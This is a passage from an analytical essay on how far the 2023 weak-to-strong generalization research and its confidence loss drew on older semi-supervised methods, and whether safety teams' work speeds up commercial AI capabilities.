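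Even full budgets would be easy to misread. Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on expert labels. That money pays doctors and programmers to write answers, and none of it funds research into replacing them. But a good weak-to-strong method could save the company that money, so the spending is evidence of a strong incentive to develop one. It also suggests that existing label-efficient methods, after several decades of work, are not yet good enough for the company to stop buying labels. Spending on AI feedback and synthetic data is also hard to interpret, because much of it may pay for running known methods at a larger scale.

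For post-training, the defence therefore has to rely mostly on incentives. I find this fairly persuasive for tasks such as coding, where labels are expensive and better performance makes money, and less persuasive where ordinary human ratings are enough.

Safety and commercial motives are also harder to separate here than they were in 1998. Burns and colleagues discuss both RLHF and Constitutional AI as ways of aligning language models, and companies use the same kind of training to make their products useful. If people who joined a company to work on safety developed its system of AI feedback, that system doesn't show what the industry would have built without them. The defence that label-efficient learning would advance as fast without safety researchers may therefore have to exclude some of the most relevant investment.

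## Are the methods already in the semi-supervised literature?

Most of the methods were already in the semi-supervised literature. The method that worked best on language tasks in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiment is a small variation on one that researchers at the University of Michigan and Google introduced in 2014 for noisy labels. If the older method does nearly the same job, a company could have used it instead, and the new one adds little to capabilities. But the experiment gave people a reason to use the old method on a kind of problem that earlier work had mostly ignored, and the value of that is harder to estimate.

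### The confidence loss

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. In plain fine-tuning on weak labels, the loss is the cross-entropy (CE) between the student's prediction and the weak label. This penalty is smallest when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. For their best method on the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a second term:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

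All the language tasks have yes-or-no answers, so each prediction is a single probability:

- f is the student's probability that the answer is "yes".
- w is the weak supervisor's probability.
- h is the student's own prediction, hardened to a definite answer: 1 if f is above a threshold, and 0 if it isn't.
- α is the weight that the student's own answer gets.

The two terms can be combined into one, which makes the method easier to understand:

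loss = CE(f, (1 − α) × w + α × h)

The student therefore trains towards a single target, a mixture of its supervisor's label and its own answer. Suppose the weak supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the two have equal weight (α = 0.5). The confidence loss hardens the student's 0.8 to 1, so the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Plain fine-tuning would use a target of 0.3 and push the student towards "no", while the confidence loss only makes it less sure of "yes". The push is also weaker, because its strength depends on the distance between prediction and target, which falls from 0.5 to 0.15.

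For the largest students, α rose to 0.75. The target in the example is then 0.825, slightly above the student's own 0.8, so the student becomes a little more confident even though its supervisor disagrees.

Once α reaches 0.5, the target can never fall on the supervisor's side of one half, since even a weak label of 0 only brings it down to 0.5. The weak labels matter most at the start, when the student learns from its supervisor what the task is, because α begins at zero and rises steadily over the first 20% of training. Later, a weak label can still lower the student's confidence in an answer, sometimes enough to change the answer.

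The threshold also changes with each batch (the group of examples that the model processes in one update). Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of the examples in the batch harden to "yes". If most of the other examples score above 0.8, the student's 0.8 hardens to 0 and the target is 0.15. This makes sense only because the team had balanced its datasets so that about half of the true answers were "yes". The team says the technique is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

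### Two older versions of the loss

The second term is almost the same as entropy minimisation, the 2004 method of Grandvalet and Bengio. If the student's unrounded prediction f replaces the hardened answer h, the term becomes CE(f, f), which is the entropy of the prediction. The 2004 method applies this penalty to unlabelled examples, while the 2023 method applies its version to weakly labelled ones. Grandvalet and Bengio also suggested increasing the weight of the penalty slowly so that training does not settle early on a poor solution, and the gradual rise of α does much the same.

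Burns and colleagues also tried the entropy penalty. It helped in early experiments that trained only a simple classifier on top of a frozen model, but it generally did worse than the confidence loss when they fine-tuned the whole model. Hardening the student's answer therefore seems to matter.

The closest match is the work from Michigan and Google. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, trained image-recognition networks towards

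β × given label + (1 − β) × the network's own prediction

The "soft" version uses the network's predicted probabilities, while the "hard" version treats its most likely answer as certain. For yes-or-no questions, the hard version with β = 1 − α has the same form as the confidence loss, except that its threshold stays at 0.5.

The reasoning was also similar. Reed and colleagues worked partly with photographs in which people had drawn boxes around some objects and missed others. If a photograph shows two people and only one has a box, ordinary training penalises the network for finding the second person. To avoid the penalty, the network has to learn a difference between the two people that has nothing to do with being a person. When its own prediction counts towards the target, the penalty shrinks. Reed and colleagues wrote that this gives the network a justification to disagree with a label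 that doesn't fit what it has learned. They also warned that a network that gave its labels too little weight could end up as a "delusional agent".

The table applies each loss to the same example, with a weak label of 0.3, a student prediction of 0.8 and equal weights.

| Method | Training target |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.3 |
| Soft bootstrapping, Reed and colleagues | 0.55 |
| Hard bootstrapping, Reed and colleagues | 0.65 |
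| Confidence loss, Burns and colleagues | 0.65 (or 0.15 if 0.8 is in the lower half of the batch) |

The last two rows differ only in the moving threshold and the gradual rise of α. Burns and colleagues found that the moving threshold had a small or neutral effect for most pairs of models and most datasets, though it helped significantly in a few settings. The rise of α resembles the 2004 suggestion. A developer who had combined the two older papers would therefore probably have got most of the benefit. Burns and colleagues cite both papers and describe the relationship.

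### How well the loss works

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student recovered almost the whole gap on many of the datasets.

The same idea had achieved much less in 2004. Besides modest gains on artificial data, Grandvalet and Bengio reported a test in which a program sorted photographs of faces into seven emotions, with a tenth of the pictures labelled. The error rate fell from 53.6% to 52.0%, a change no larger than the uncertainty in the measurement. The experiments are too different to compare directly, but the most likely reason for the much larger effect in 2023 is that the student model, GPT-4, had learned a great deal before it saw any weak labels. Training a model to be more confident in its own answers helps only if those answers are good, so most of the method's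 improvement came from pretraining, which the industry was advancing anyway.

Burns and colleagues also found that under plain fine-tuning, students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. The loss reduced this copying, and it affected agreement on the supervisor's wrong answers much more than agreement on the right ones. In a handful of settings, the student was closer to the true labels, which it never saw, than to the weak labels it trained on.

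The team also compared stopping training at the best point according to the true labels with stopping at the best point according to the weak labels. The timing matters because a student with a much weaker supervisor often improves at first and then gets worse as it picks up the supervisor's errors. When the supervisor was much weaker, using the true labels added about 15 points of PGR under plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss. The loss therefore provides part of the benefit of stopping at the right time, which is useful because nobody could choose that time as well without true labels.

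The method has clear limits:

- With smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.
- It helped little, or did harm, when supervisor and student were close in size.
- It also did badly on datasets where larger models perform worse even with true labels.

The moving threshold also needs a short list of possible answers. This limit matters more for commercial use, because a long reply to a user has no such list. The team tried a variant that multiplies the two models' probabilities instead, which they thought might be easier to adapt to written answers. It beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks but performed poorly compared with the main method.

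### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Burns and colleagues use "bootstrapping" differently, to mean a chain of models in which each one labels examples for the next larger one. In the chess experiments, each chain had two intermediate models, and every step used 50,000 new puzzles.

The chain helped in chess because plain fine-tuning with a given supervisor recovered a smaller share of the gap as the student grew, and accuracy levelled off. Replacing one large step with three small ones kept accuracy rising with the size of the student. Early experiments showed only small improvements on the language tasks, where larger gaps did not lower the PGR, and none in reward modelling.

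The chess chain is self-training in stages, with a bigger model at each stage. Reed and colleagues trace the basic idea to a 1995 program by Yarowsky that worked out which sense of a word a sentence was using. It started from a few labelled sentences, labelled more, learned new rules from the larger set, and repeated the cycle. Google's Noisy Student is a closer precedent because it also used a larger student, but its students always trained on ImageNet's true labels as well. In the chess chain, only the first model trained on true answers, so errors could pass from one model to the next without correction.

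Safety researchers had their own reason to try a chain. According to Burns and colleagues, writers on alignment had proposed since at least 2018 that people might first align a slightly superhuman model, then use it to help align a smarter one. The idea therefore had precedents in both alignment and mainstream research. The mainstream precedent was so close that the chess result adds little as a method, and is more useful as evidence about when small steps work better than a large one.

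### What else the team tried

Burns and colleagues got their best results in reward modelling by first training the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, ignoring which replies people had preferred. Only then did the student see the weak labels. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, although it also raised the ceiling. They cite a 2015 precedent for the technique and note that developers already build reward models from models fine-tuned on examples of good behaviour. A company following normal practice would therefore have had much of this benefit already.

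Many other standard techniques failed:

- Training only on the weak supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%.
- Rewording each question and training the student to give consistent answers brought no improvement on the datasets the team tried.
- Keeping a running average of the student's weights brought no improvement either.
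- A loss function designed for noisy labels did no better than ordinary cross-entropy.

The first two are the main components of FixMatch, and Mean Teacher relies on a running average. These were among the most successful ideas in semi-supervised image classification, but they did little in this setting. The team did not tune every method carefully, so some might work with more effort.

The failures weaken the defence a little. The confidence loss was already in the literature, but nobody could be sure from the literature that it would work with GPT-4 while better-known related methods would not. Finding that out required running the comparison, which was a modest contribution because there were few obvious candidates and all of them were public.

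### What the older work had left out

Most earlier teacher-student research assumed that the teacher was at least as good as the student. Burns and colleagues name two exceptions, Noisy Student and a 2018 paper by Furlanello and colleagues. In both, the student started from random weights and had access to true labels. Unlike those students, one that has already learned most of what it needs and gets only weak labels requires much less training, and its earlier learning provides good grounds for departing from some of the labels.

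The errors differ too. Much of the work on noisy labels assumes that mistakes are random, while a weak model's mistakes depend on the example. A weak model may get nearly every question with a double negative wrong, for instance, and a student model can learn that pattern.

In an experiment with school science questions, Burns and colleagues gave student models two kinds of weak labels with the same accuracy. One kind came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could copy it exactly. They made the other kind by flipping true labels at random. Students barely improved on the supervisor they could copy, but clearly beat the randomly flipped labels. A method that does well against random noise may therefore do badly with a weak supervisor.

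Larger students also copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, but they note that earlier researchers reported a related difficulty in distillation, where students often fail to match their teachers exactly.

Other researchers had been approaching the same situation. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) describes a growing practice of training one language model on another's answers, which works even when the teacher is the weaker model. The papers it cites for this practice go back to 2021, and it dates the observation that a student can outperform its teacher to 2006 or earlier. So the basic effect was known, though nobody had measured it across such a wide range of model sizes.

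### Why a student can correct its teacher

The same paper, by researchers at MIT and Northwestern University, separates two effects. Pseudolabel correction means the student is more accurate than the labels it trained on. Coverage expansion means the student also does well on examples the teacher didn't label.

The paper's example is a crude rule for sorting film reviews. The rule marks a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student given only the words that appear in a review can match these labels perfectly by checking for the same two words. It then repeats every mistake the rule makes and has no basis for labelling the other reviews. A student that starts from a pretrained model's representation of the whole review can avoid some of these mistakes and label the other reviews more accurately.

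Existing theory about learning from rules of this kind accounted for neither effect. One bound from 2020, simplified for this example, guarantees only that

student's error ≤ covered share × 4α(1 − α) + uncovered share

where α is the error rate of the rule's labels. Suppose the rule covers half of all reviews and gets 10% of those wrong. The bound is then 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5, or 68%, which is worse than tossing a coin. It allows the student to be wrong on 36% of the covered reviews, though the labels themselves are wrong on only 10%, and it counts every uncovered review as a mistake. The bound is this loose because it ignores what kind of student is learning.

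The 2024 theory rests on a condition called expansion. Take two groups of examples, A and B, and a rule for which examples are neighbours, such as reviews that paraphrase each other. For a part U of B, let N(U) be all the neighbours of its members. B expands to A, with constants c and q, if

P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B) whenever P(U | B) > q

Here P(U | B) is the share of B that lies in U, and P(N(U) | A) is the share of A that neighbours U. Every sizeable part of B must have neighbours that make up a sizeable part of A. For example, with c = 0.5 and q = 0.1, a part containing 20% of B must have neighbours that make up more than 10% of A.

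For pseudolabel correction, A is the set of examples the teacher labelled wrongly and B the set it labelled correctly. Suppose the two sets are well connected in this sense and the student gives neighbours the same answer. If the student copies a wrong label, it will also get correctly labelled neighbours wrong, and so fit the weak labels less well. The student can then fit the teacher's labels best overall by correcting the teacher's mistake.

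Under some further conditions, and for a student that always treats neighbours alike, the theorem for each class is

student's true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

Suppose 20% of the weak labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 10% of all the labels, and c is 0.6. The bound is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 12%, so the student must be more accurate than its teacher. With c = 0, the bound would be 30%, the sum of the two rates. The paper also proves a version for students that treat most neighbours alike, which is closer to how real models behave.

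The researchers tested the theory with the "incredible" and "horrible" rule on IMDb reviews:

| Reviews that the rule covers | Rule's error | Bound on the student's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The theory predicted correction for negative reviews and not for positive ones, and the results agreed. On reviews containing neither word, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, far better than guessing. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one simple task and relies on a rough search to estimate c.

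Parts of this theory are old. Researchers had used expansion to analyse co-training since 2004, and the 2024 paper shows that its result for unlabelled examples includes Blum and Mitchell's 1998 theorem as a special case. A 2020 theory of self-training already guaranteed a form of pseudolabel correction. But adapted directly to the film reviews, that theory works only when the rule covers at least two thirds of them and small changes to the input almost never mislead the student. The 2024 paper removes both restrictions and treats the two effects together.

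The paper proposes no new training method, so its direct contribution to capabilities is close to zero. The US National Science Foundation and OpenAI's grants for alignment research both helped fund it, so neither side can easily use it as an example in the argument about who would have done the work.

### Later theory

In the expansion account, the student corrects its teacher's mistakes because it can't easily copy the teacher. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, studied a harder case, in which the student can represent its teacher exactly and the teacher is barely better than chance. Their simple mathematical model has linear classifiers and normally distributed features. The teacher learns from n true labels and then labels n^u examples for the student, where u is greater than 1. If n is 1,000 and u is 1.5, the student gets about 32,000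 weak labels.

In this model, the student also guesses at random when it has too few weak labels, but its error tends to zero when it has enough. The true pattern stands out more clearly in the student's features than in the teacher's. Each weak label reflects that pattern only slightly, but the signal adds up over many examples, while the teacher's errors spread across a huge number of irrelevant features. In some cases, the same student would have failed if trained directly on the n true labels.

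This seems to conflict with Burns and colleagues' expectation that a student with unlimited data would copy its teacher perfectly. However, Wu and Sahai's student always has more features than examples, so it never has enough data to learn its teacher exactly. The result holds only in the limit of very large problems and under strong assumptions, so a company cannot use it to decide how many weak labels to buy. It does show that many very poor labels can in principle be more useful than a few good ones, which would matter commercially if it held for real models.

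Practical use often involves several supervisors, such as a few small models and some hand-written rules. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, asked which of them a student should learn from. The obvious answer is the most accurate ones, but this can be badly wrong. They divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, and so inherits, and a part that it filters out. In the simplest case,

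student's error = the error it would have with true labels + the inherited part

A supervisor with large errors that the student filters out can therefore be a better teacher than one with small errors that the student copies. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student beats them in one, with an error of 3, and does worse in the other, with an error of 6.

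Li and Cai also proved that no amount of unlabelled data can settle the choice. They constructed two situations that look identical without true labels, but a student does better than a given supervisor in one and worse than the same supervisor in the other. Telling the situations apart requires some true labels, though the number can be small. Their proofs cover students that are linear in the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

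Their result is the closest this theory comes to practical advice. Weighting labelling rules by their estimated accuracy, as Snorkel does, is still sensible for producing accurate labels, but it may be the wrong aim for training a good student. The work builds on a 2024 result by Charikar and colleagues, which linked a student's improvement to how far it departs from its supervisor's labels. Both results came after the 2023 paper and took up its question, so they are harder to credit to the older field.

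### How much was new

The defence is strong for the training methods themselves. The confidence loss, the chain of models and the extra step in reward modelling all had close precedents, and the most effective method had the closest one. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the confidence loss would have had a side effect of nine days if nothing like it had existed. If the 2014 loss already supplied 90% of the benefit, the side effect would be less than one day.

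This calculation assumes that developers would have thought to use the older loss to train a large pretrained model on labels from a much weaker one. A published method doesn't speed up progress until someone applies it, and for nine years the 2014 loss was used mainly to clean up noisy labels. Burns and colleagues found that such a simple change could recover most of a very large gap on some tasks. A developer who learns this can skip the search for a method that works, which the older literature did not make possible. The remaining side effect depends on how soon someone else would have tried the same combination.

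The 2023 methods are also the easiest to check, because their inventors listed the precedents. Later methods, including those found by AI agents, may draw less on the older literature. The close match between the confidence loss and its 2014 precedent is not evidence about these later methods.

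## Does access to large models make safety teams harder to replace?

Access to large models made the 2023 experiment hard for outsiders to match at the time, but it gave the safety team no advantage over other OpenAI teams, which had the same models. Outsiders could have found the basic effect with small public models, but they would probably have missed the most useful result, because the confidence loss helps most when the student model is very large.

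The scale objection is that if a method works only with very large models, researchers who have only small ones won't find it, however many of them there are. Most academic work on label efficiency used small image classifiers, while Burns and colleagues had access to the whole GPT-4 family.

### What outsiders lacked in 2023

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. It lists the model as available only through an online interface, so outsiders could send GPT-4 text and read its replies but could not download it. For the language tasks in the weak-to-strong experiment, the team replaced each model's last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs yes or no, and then fine-tuned the model. This requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

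Outsiders also lacked a matching set of smaller models. All the models in the experiment shared GPT-4's general design and training text, so they differed mainly in size. When supervisor and student come from different developers, differences in their training text can also affect the result.

However, the team did much of its development work cheaply. It tuned its methods only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 language datasets, and it kept the full GPT-4 for testing. The first positive results for the confidence loss and for the chain of models came from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from a frozen model's internal features. Probes train much faster than whole models, and the team found that they showed similar trends. GPT-4 therefore served mainly to check methods that the team had already found. (The smaller models also belonged to OpenAI, and some of them may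 have been larger than anything an outside group could use.)

### How the results changed with model size

On the language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap with the same supervisor, and the largest often recovered over half of it. In chess, larger students recovered less. Some did worse after training on a much weaker supervisor's labels than with no fine-tuning. They had already seen many chess games in pretraining, and the weak labels apparently made them play worse. In reward modelling, students recovered little of the gap, and larger students did not clearly recover more.

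An outsider with only small models could not have predicted how large student models would behave, since the trends for language and chess ran in opposite directions. The confidence loss would have been especially easy to miss, because it worked well only with large students.

The success of prompting also depended on model size. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five examples with weak labels into the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Small students did badly with this method, while the largest matched or beat plain fine-tuning, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss was usually better still. Outsiders could have run a version of this test in 2023, because prompting needs only the online interface. Their test would have been less clean, since the public version of GPT-4 had already gone through post-training.

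Later studies also found that the effect of model size depends on the setting. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. For Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, training on easy questions provided close to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (model weights). Performance fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. The paper came out a month after OpenAI's, so at least one other team was already doing related work on fairly large open models.

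*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports a less favourable trend in pretraining for students that learned from another model's predictions. Students with smaller teachers still improved on unfamiliar kinds of text and on later tests of ability. But on text like their training data, larger students had more trouble, and the student with 8 billion parameters did worse with every smaller teacher than without one.

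The amount of training data can also change a result. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student larger than its teacher outperformed it only when training data from the teacher was limited. With enough data, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's. An experiment with little data can therefore make a weak teacher look more useful than it would be in a long training run, so developers need to test these methods at the scale at which they plan to use them.

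### Finding the effect with small models

The best reply to the scale objection is in an appendix to the original paper, where Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with image models. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified 56.6% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a 2021 method that learns from images without labels. The team trained a linear probe on each student's features using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, then tested the probes on another 10,000.

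| Student | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly beat their supervisor. The better one gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of its gap, whereas larger students recovered a larger share on the language tasks. Two students are too few to establish a trend. The experiment didn't require GPT-4 or a large computing budget, so an academic group could have run it in 2021. The paper lists among the advantages of its set-up that it works with any pair of models and doesn't need expensive ones.

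EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later reproduced the language result with open models. Its supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters, and its student was Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. It used 25 datasets, mostly from the original paper, and set aside four on which supervisor, student and ceiling model were all nearly perfect. The PGR was above zero on all 21 others. (EleutherAI scored how well a model ranked examples rather than its accuracy, so its PGRs are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.)

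Most of EleutherAI's attempts to improve on this failed:

- Letting the trained student relabel the data and training a fresh copy on the new labels brought no consistent gain over two rounds.
- Training only on examples where the student was unsure did not clearly help.
- Probes did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training, whether they made the final predictions, removed suspicious labels or replaced them.

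The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but this is weak evidence that the loss helps. If it made no difference, an advantage this large would still occur about 8% or 13% of the time, depending on the statistical test.

EleutherAI had expected little from the loss at this size. It had estimated where its models would fall on OpenAI's charts, and students in that range had gained little. Its assumptions imply that the Llama student had about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's training compute. That fraction is probably far too low, because the estimate assumes that training data grows in step with model size. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent open models trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as a well-known 2022 study recommended. EleutherAI also warned that its negative results might not hold for larger models.

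The replication therefore supports both sides. It shows that a group with small models could have found the basic effect. But that group would have had little reason to pursue the confidence loss, whose success with GPT-4 is the more commercially valuable finding.

Other researchers have since studied larger sets of open models. *EnsemW2S* (2025) used the Pythia family, which comes in many sizes, to measure how results change with scale. Its method, which combines several weak supervisors, improved results consistently except where the models were too small to learn the task. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks, using OpenAI's confidence loss, to see whether similarity between supervisor and student predicts the student's gain. The students had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, although much larger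 open models were available by then. Computing costs may now limit outside research more than access to weights does.

### How far behind are open models now?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The gap is about 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

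The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

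Outsiders can now work with far stronger students than OpenAI had in 2023. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126 at its release. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 152. The earlier Kimi K2.5 scores 148, although it took only about a quarter as much computing power to train as GPT-4.

Suppose an outside group has the same skills and the same question as a company's safety team, and lacks only its access to large models. The outside group could do the same experiment as soon as a comparable open model came out. For the earlier example of a method worth 5% of AI progress, a lag of four months gives a side effect of about six days, and a lag of seven months gives about eleven.

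These figures apply to work done in 2026. They don't show how long outsiders in 2023 would have waited for an open equivalent of GPT-4. An outside group also needs enough computing power to retrain the model it downloads, so the true delay may be longer than the lag.

### Capability teams in the same company

The right comparison for a safety team inside OpenAI is the company's capability teams, not universities. If OpenAI had employed no safety researchers, its capability teams would still have had the GPT-4 family, the ChatGPT reward data, and a direct commercial use for any method that worked. They almost certainly had far more people, since the weak-to-strong paper has only 12 authors.

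The safety team was also in close contact with these colleagues. The weak-to-strong paper thanks Jakub Pachocki, John Schulman and Alec Radford, who all worked on OpenAI's main models, for technical insights. To explain why extra training on conversations might improve reward models, it cites a 2017 finding by Radford and others that a language model trained on online reviews learns to represent sentiment clearly. Ilya Sutskever is an author of both papers.

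Access to GPT-4 therefore can't have made the safety team irreplaceable within OpenAI, and the lag of open models doesn't matter for this comparison. The lead time depends on whether and when a capability team would have asked the same question. Burns and colleagues formed their team in July 2023 and released the paper that December, so a capability team with the same idea could probably have finished within about five months.

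Without safety researchers, OpenAI's capability teams might never have started this work. A company that already has human ratings for its reward models has little reason to test how well it could do with worse labels, and the poor results in reward modelling would have discouraged a team that wanted a better product by the next release. But companies don't publish everything they try, so the absence of an earlier paper from those teams is weak evidence that nobody there had tried this.

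Results also spread faster inside a company. Burns and colleagues released a new version of their code for yes-or-no tasks, which, according to its notes, is not well tested and does not use the paper's exact settings. The ChatGPT reward data stayed private, and the paper's charts do not name the individual language datasets. Outsiders therefore had to rebuild part of the work, while colleagues at OpenAI could rerun the original experiments on the original data and ask the designers for help.

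Knowledge also moves between companies when people change jobs. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, later worked on Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

Being inside a company can therefore make a safety team's side effect either very small or unusually large. If the method worth 5% of AI progress works in commercial training, and a capability team in the same company would have found it a month later, the side effect is about a day and a half. The side effect is larger if nobody else in the company would have looked, an outside group would have published the method a year later, and the company would have needed three more months to rebuild and test it. The lead time is then 15 months, and the side effect for that company is about 23 days. Fast internal spread adds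 to the side effect only if the company's other teams would not have found the method themselves.

If a company has a fixed amount of computing power, whatever the safety team uses is unavailable to the capability teams. OpenAI's experiments with GPT-4 may therefore have slowed the company's other research slightly, which would offset part of any speed-up from the results. The share model doesn't include this offset, because it treats a large computing budget as an addition to the field's research input.

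## Did the new framing and the publicity draw capability researchers in?

The framing drew in at least a few researchers who wanted better performance. By 2025, groups at Chinese universities and companies had taken up the question behind the 2023 weak-to-strong paper to look for cheaper ways to train models to reason, and one had adapted the paper's metric for that purpose. There is much less evidence that the publicity drew in many such researchers.

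The new framing and the publicity raise separate objections to the replaceability defence. The framing objection is that the lasting contribution of Burns and colleagues was a question (can a weak model train a much stronger one?), along with a standard experiment and a score that anyone can try to raise for its own sake. The attention objection is that a famous laboratory's announcement, free code and grant money may have redirected more research effort than the paper's contents did, which could be true even if the question were old.

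### Earlier work with similar titles

Two earlier papers seem to address the same question. *Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) covers the case of a developer who has a few true labels and many weak ones, such as hashtags on photographs. The model first learns useful features from the weak labels, then learns the real task from the true ones. With n true labels, the gap between a trained model and the best possible one typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The paper proves that with enough weak labels, the gap can shrink almost as fast as 1/n. Cutting it to a tenth then takes about 10 times as many true labels instead of 100 times. In the standard case, this requires the number of weak labels to grow at least as fast as n², so 10 times as many true labels would require at least 100 times as many weak ones.

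This is a strong result about reducing the need for expensive labels, and ordinary concerns such as the cost of medical labels motivated the work. But "weak" describes only the labels. No weaker model teaches a stronger one, and the model still finishes its training on true labels.

*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) came closer. In its setting, a simple linear classifier has to tell two clusters of data apart. If its initial error rate is below a fixed threshold, the classifier can train on its own guesses about unlabelled examples and get as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. Halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many unlabelled examples.

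However, the threshold is very strict. For normally distributed clusters, the theorem's formula allows an error rate of at most about 0.16%, so the weak learner must already be right more than 99.8% of the time. Constants in such proofs are often far stricter than practice requires. In an example from the 2023 experiment, the GPT-2-level supervisor was right about 62% of the time. In the theorem, teacher and student are also the same classifier at different stages of training, so the student has no extra knowledge.

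Burns and colleagues do not cite Frei and colleagues. They say they are interested in huge leaps, comparable to the gap between a third-grade-level supervisor and a twelfth-grade-level student. Neither earlier paper covers that case, nor do the two precedents that Burns and colleagues name, whose students had true labels. Part of the framing was therefore new, although most of it was familiar.

### Reasoning research that started from the question

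A safety researcher may ask how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. This is almost the same as asking where the best model will get its training data once no better teacher exists, which is a question for people interested in capabilities. *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?* (2024) treats the 2023 weak-to-strong experiment as work on the capabilities question. It cites the experiment as one attempt to keep improving the strongest model without human data, and offers another, in which a strong model improves by using feedback from weaker ones.

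Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, built on the experiment much more directly. They trained a weak model on half of a set of maths problems with correct solutions, then gave a strong model the questions from the other half without any answers. The strong model was Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. The training had two stages:

1. The weak model solves each problem. The strong model also solves it, after seeing four of the weak model's solutions in its prompt. Where their final answers agree, the solutions become training data for the strong model.
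2. The improved strong model solves each problem several times. If one answer comes up often enough, the model treats it as correct. It then trains on pairs of solutions, one with that answer and one without, and learns to prefer the first.

The weak model's mistakes become useful in the second stage, as examples of what to avoid. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the results with Google's Gemma 2B as the supervisor were:

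| Model and training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 25.2% |
| Strong model, plain fine-tuning on all the weak solutions | 29.0% |
| Strong model, four weak solutions in the prompt and no training | 56.5% |
| Strong model, best result from stage one | 60.1% |
| Strong model, best result from stage two | 64.5% |

Most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning came from the prompt alone. Choosing the prompt's four examples better raised the untrained model to 64.1%, almost as high as its score after both stages of training, though Yang and colleagues note that choosing good examples is difficult in this setting. The weak model had also learned from 7,000 correct solutions, and a company that had those solutions could train the large model on them directly.

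Gains on harder problems were small. On the competition problems in the MATH dataset, the strong model scored 10.0% with plain fine-tuning, slightly below its Gemma supervisor's 11.6%, and 16.0% with the full method. Yang and colleagues then used the newer Llama 3 models on a very difficult set of 313 olympiad questions. The small model scored 11.8%, and the large one scored 12.5% with plain fine-tuning and 15.7% with the full method. The full method got ten more questions right than plain fine-tuning.

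Yang and colleagues credit the 2023 paper and use its division of the data and its idea of a ceiling. They developed their own method partly because the 2023 paper's confidence loss doesn't naturally extend to written reasoning. They also say that weak-to-strong learning differs from semi-supervised learning because the strong model sees no true answers. Their stated purposes are mixed. The introduction is about supervising systems more capable than people, while the abstract ends with the hope of a better strategy "to enhance AI reasoning powers". Their paper would at least have looked very different without the 2023 paper, so it is the clearest support for the framing objection.

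### A metric for cheaper reasoning

A year later, the safety motive had almost disappeared in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025). Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and two American institutions, wanted to avoid the heavy computation of reinforcement learning, which can take thousands of hours of processor time per run. They had small models already trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems write out solutions, then fine-tuned larger models to imitate them. They mention superhuman models briefly, as a case where no stronger teacher may exist, and credit Burns and colleagues with the general approach.

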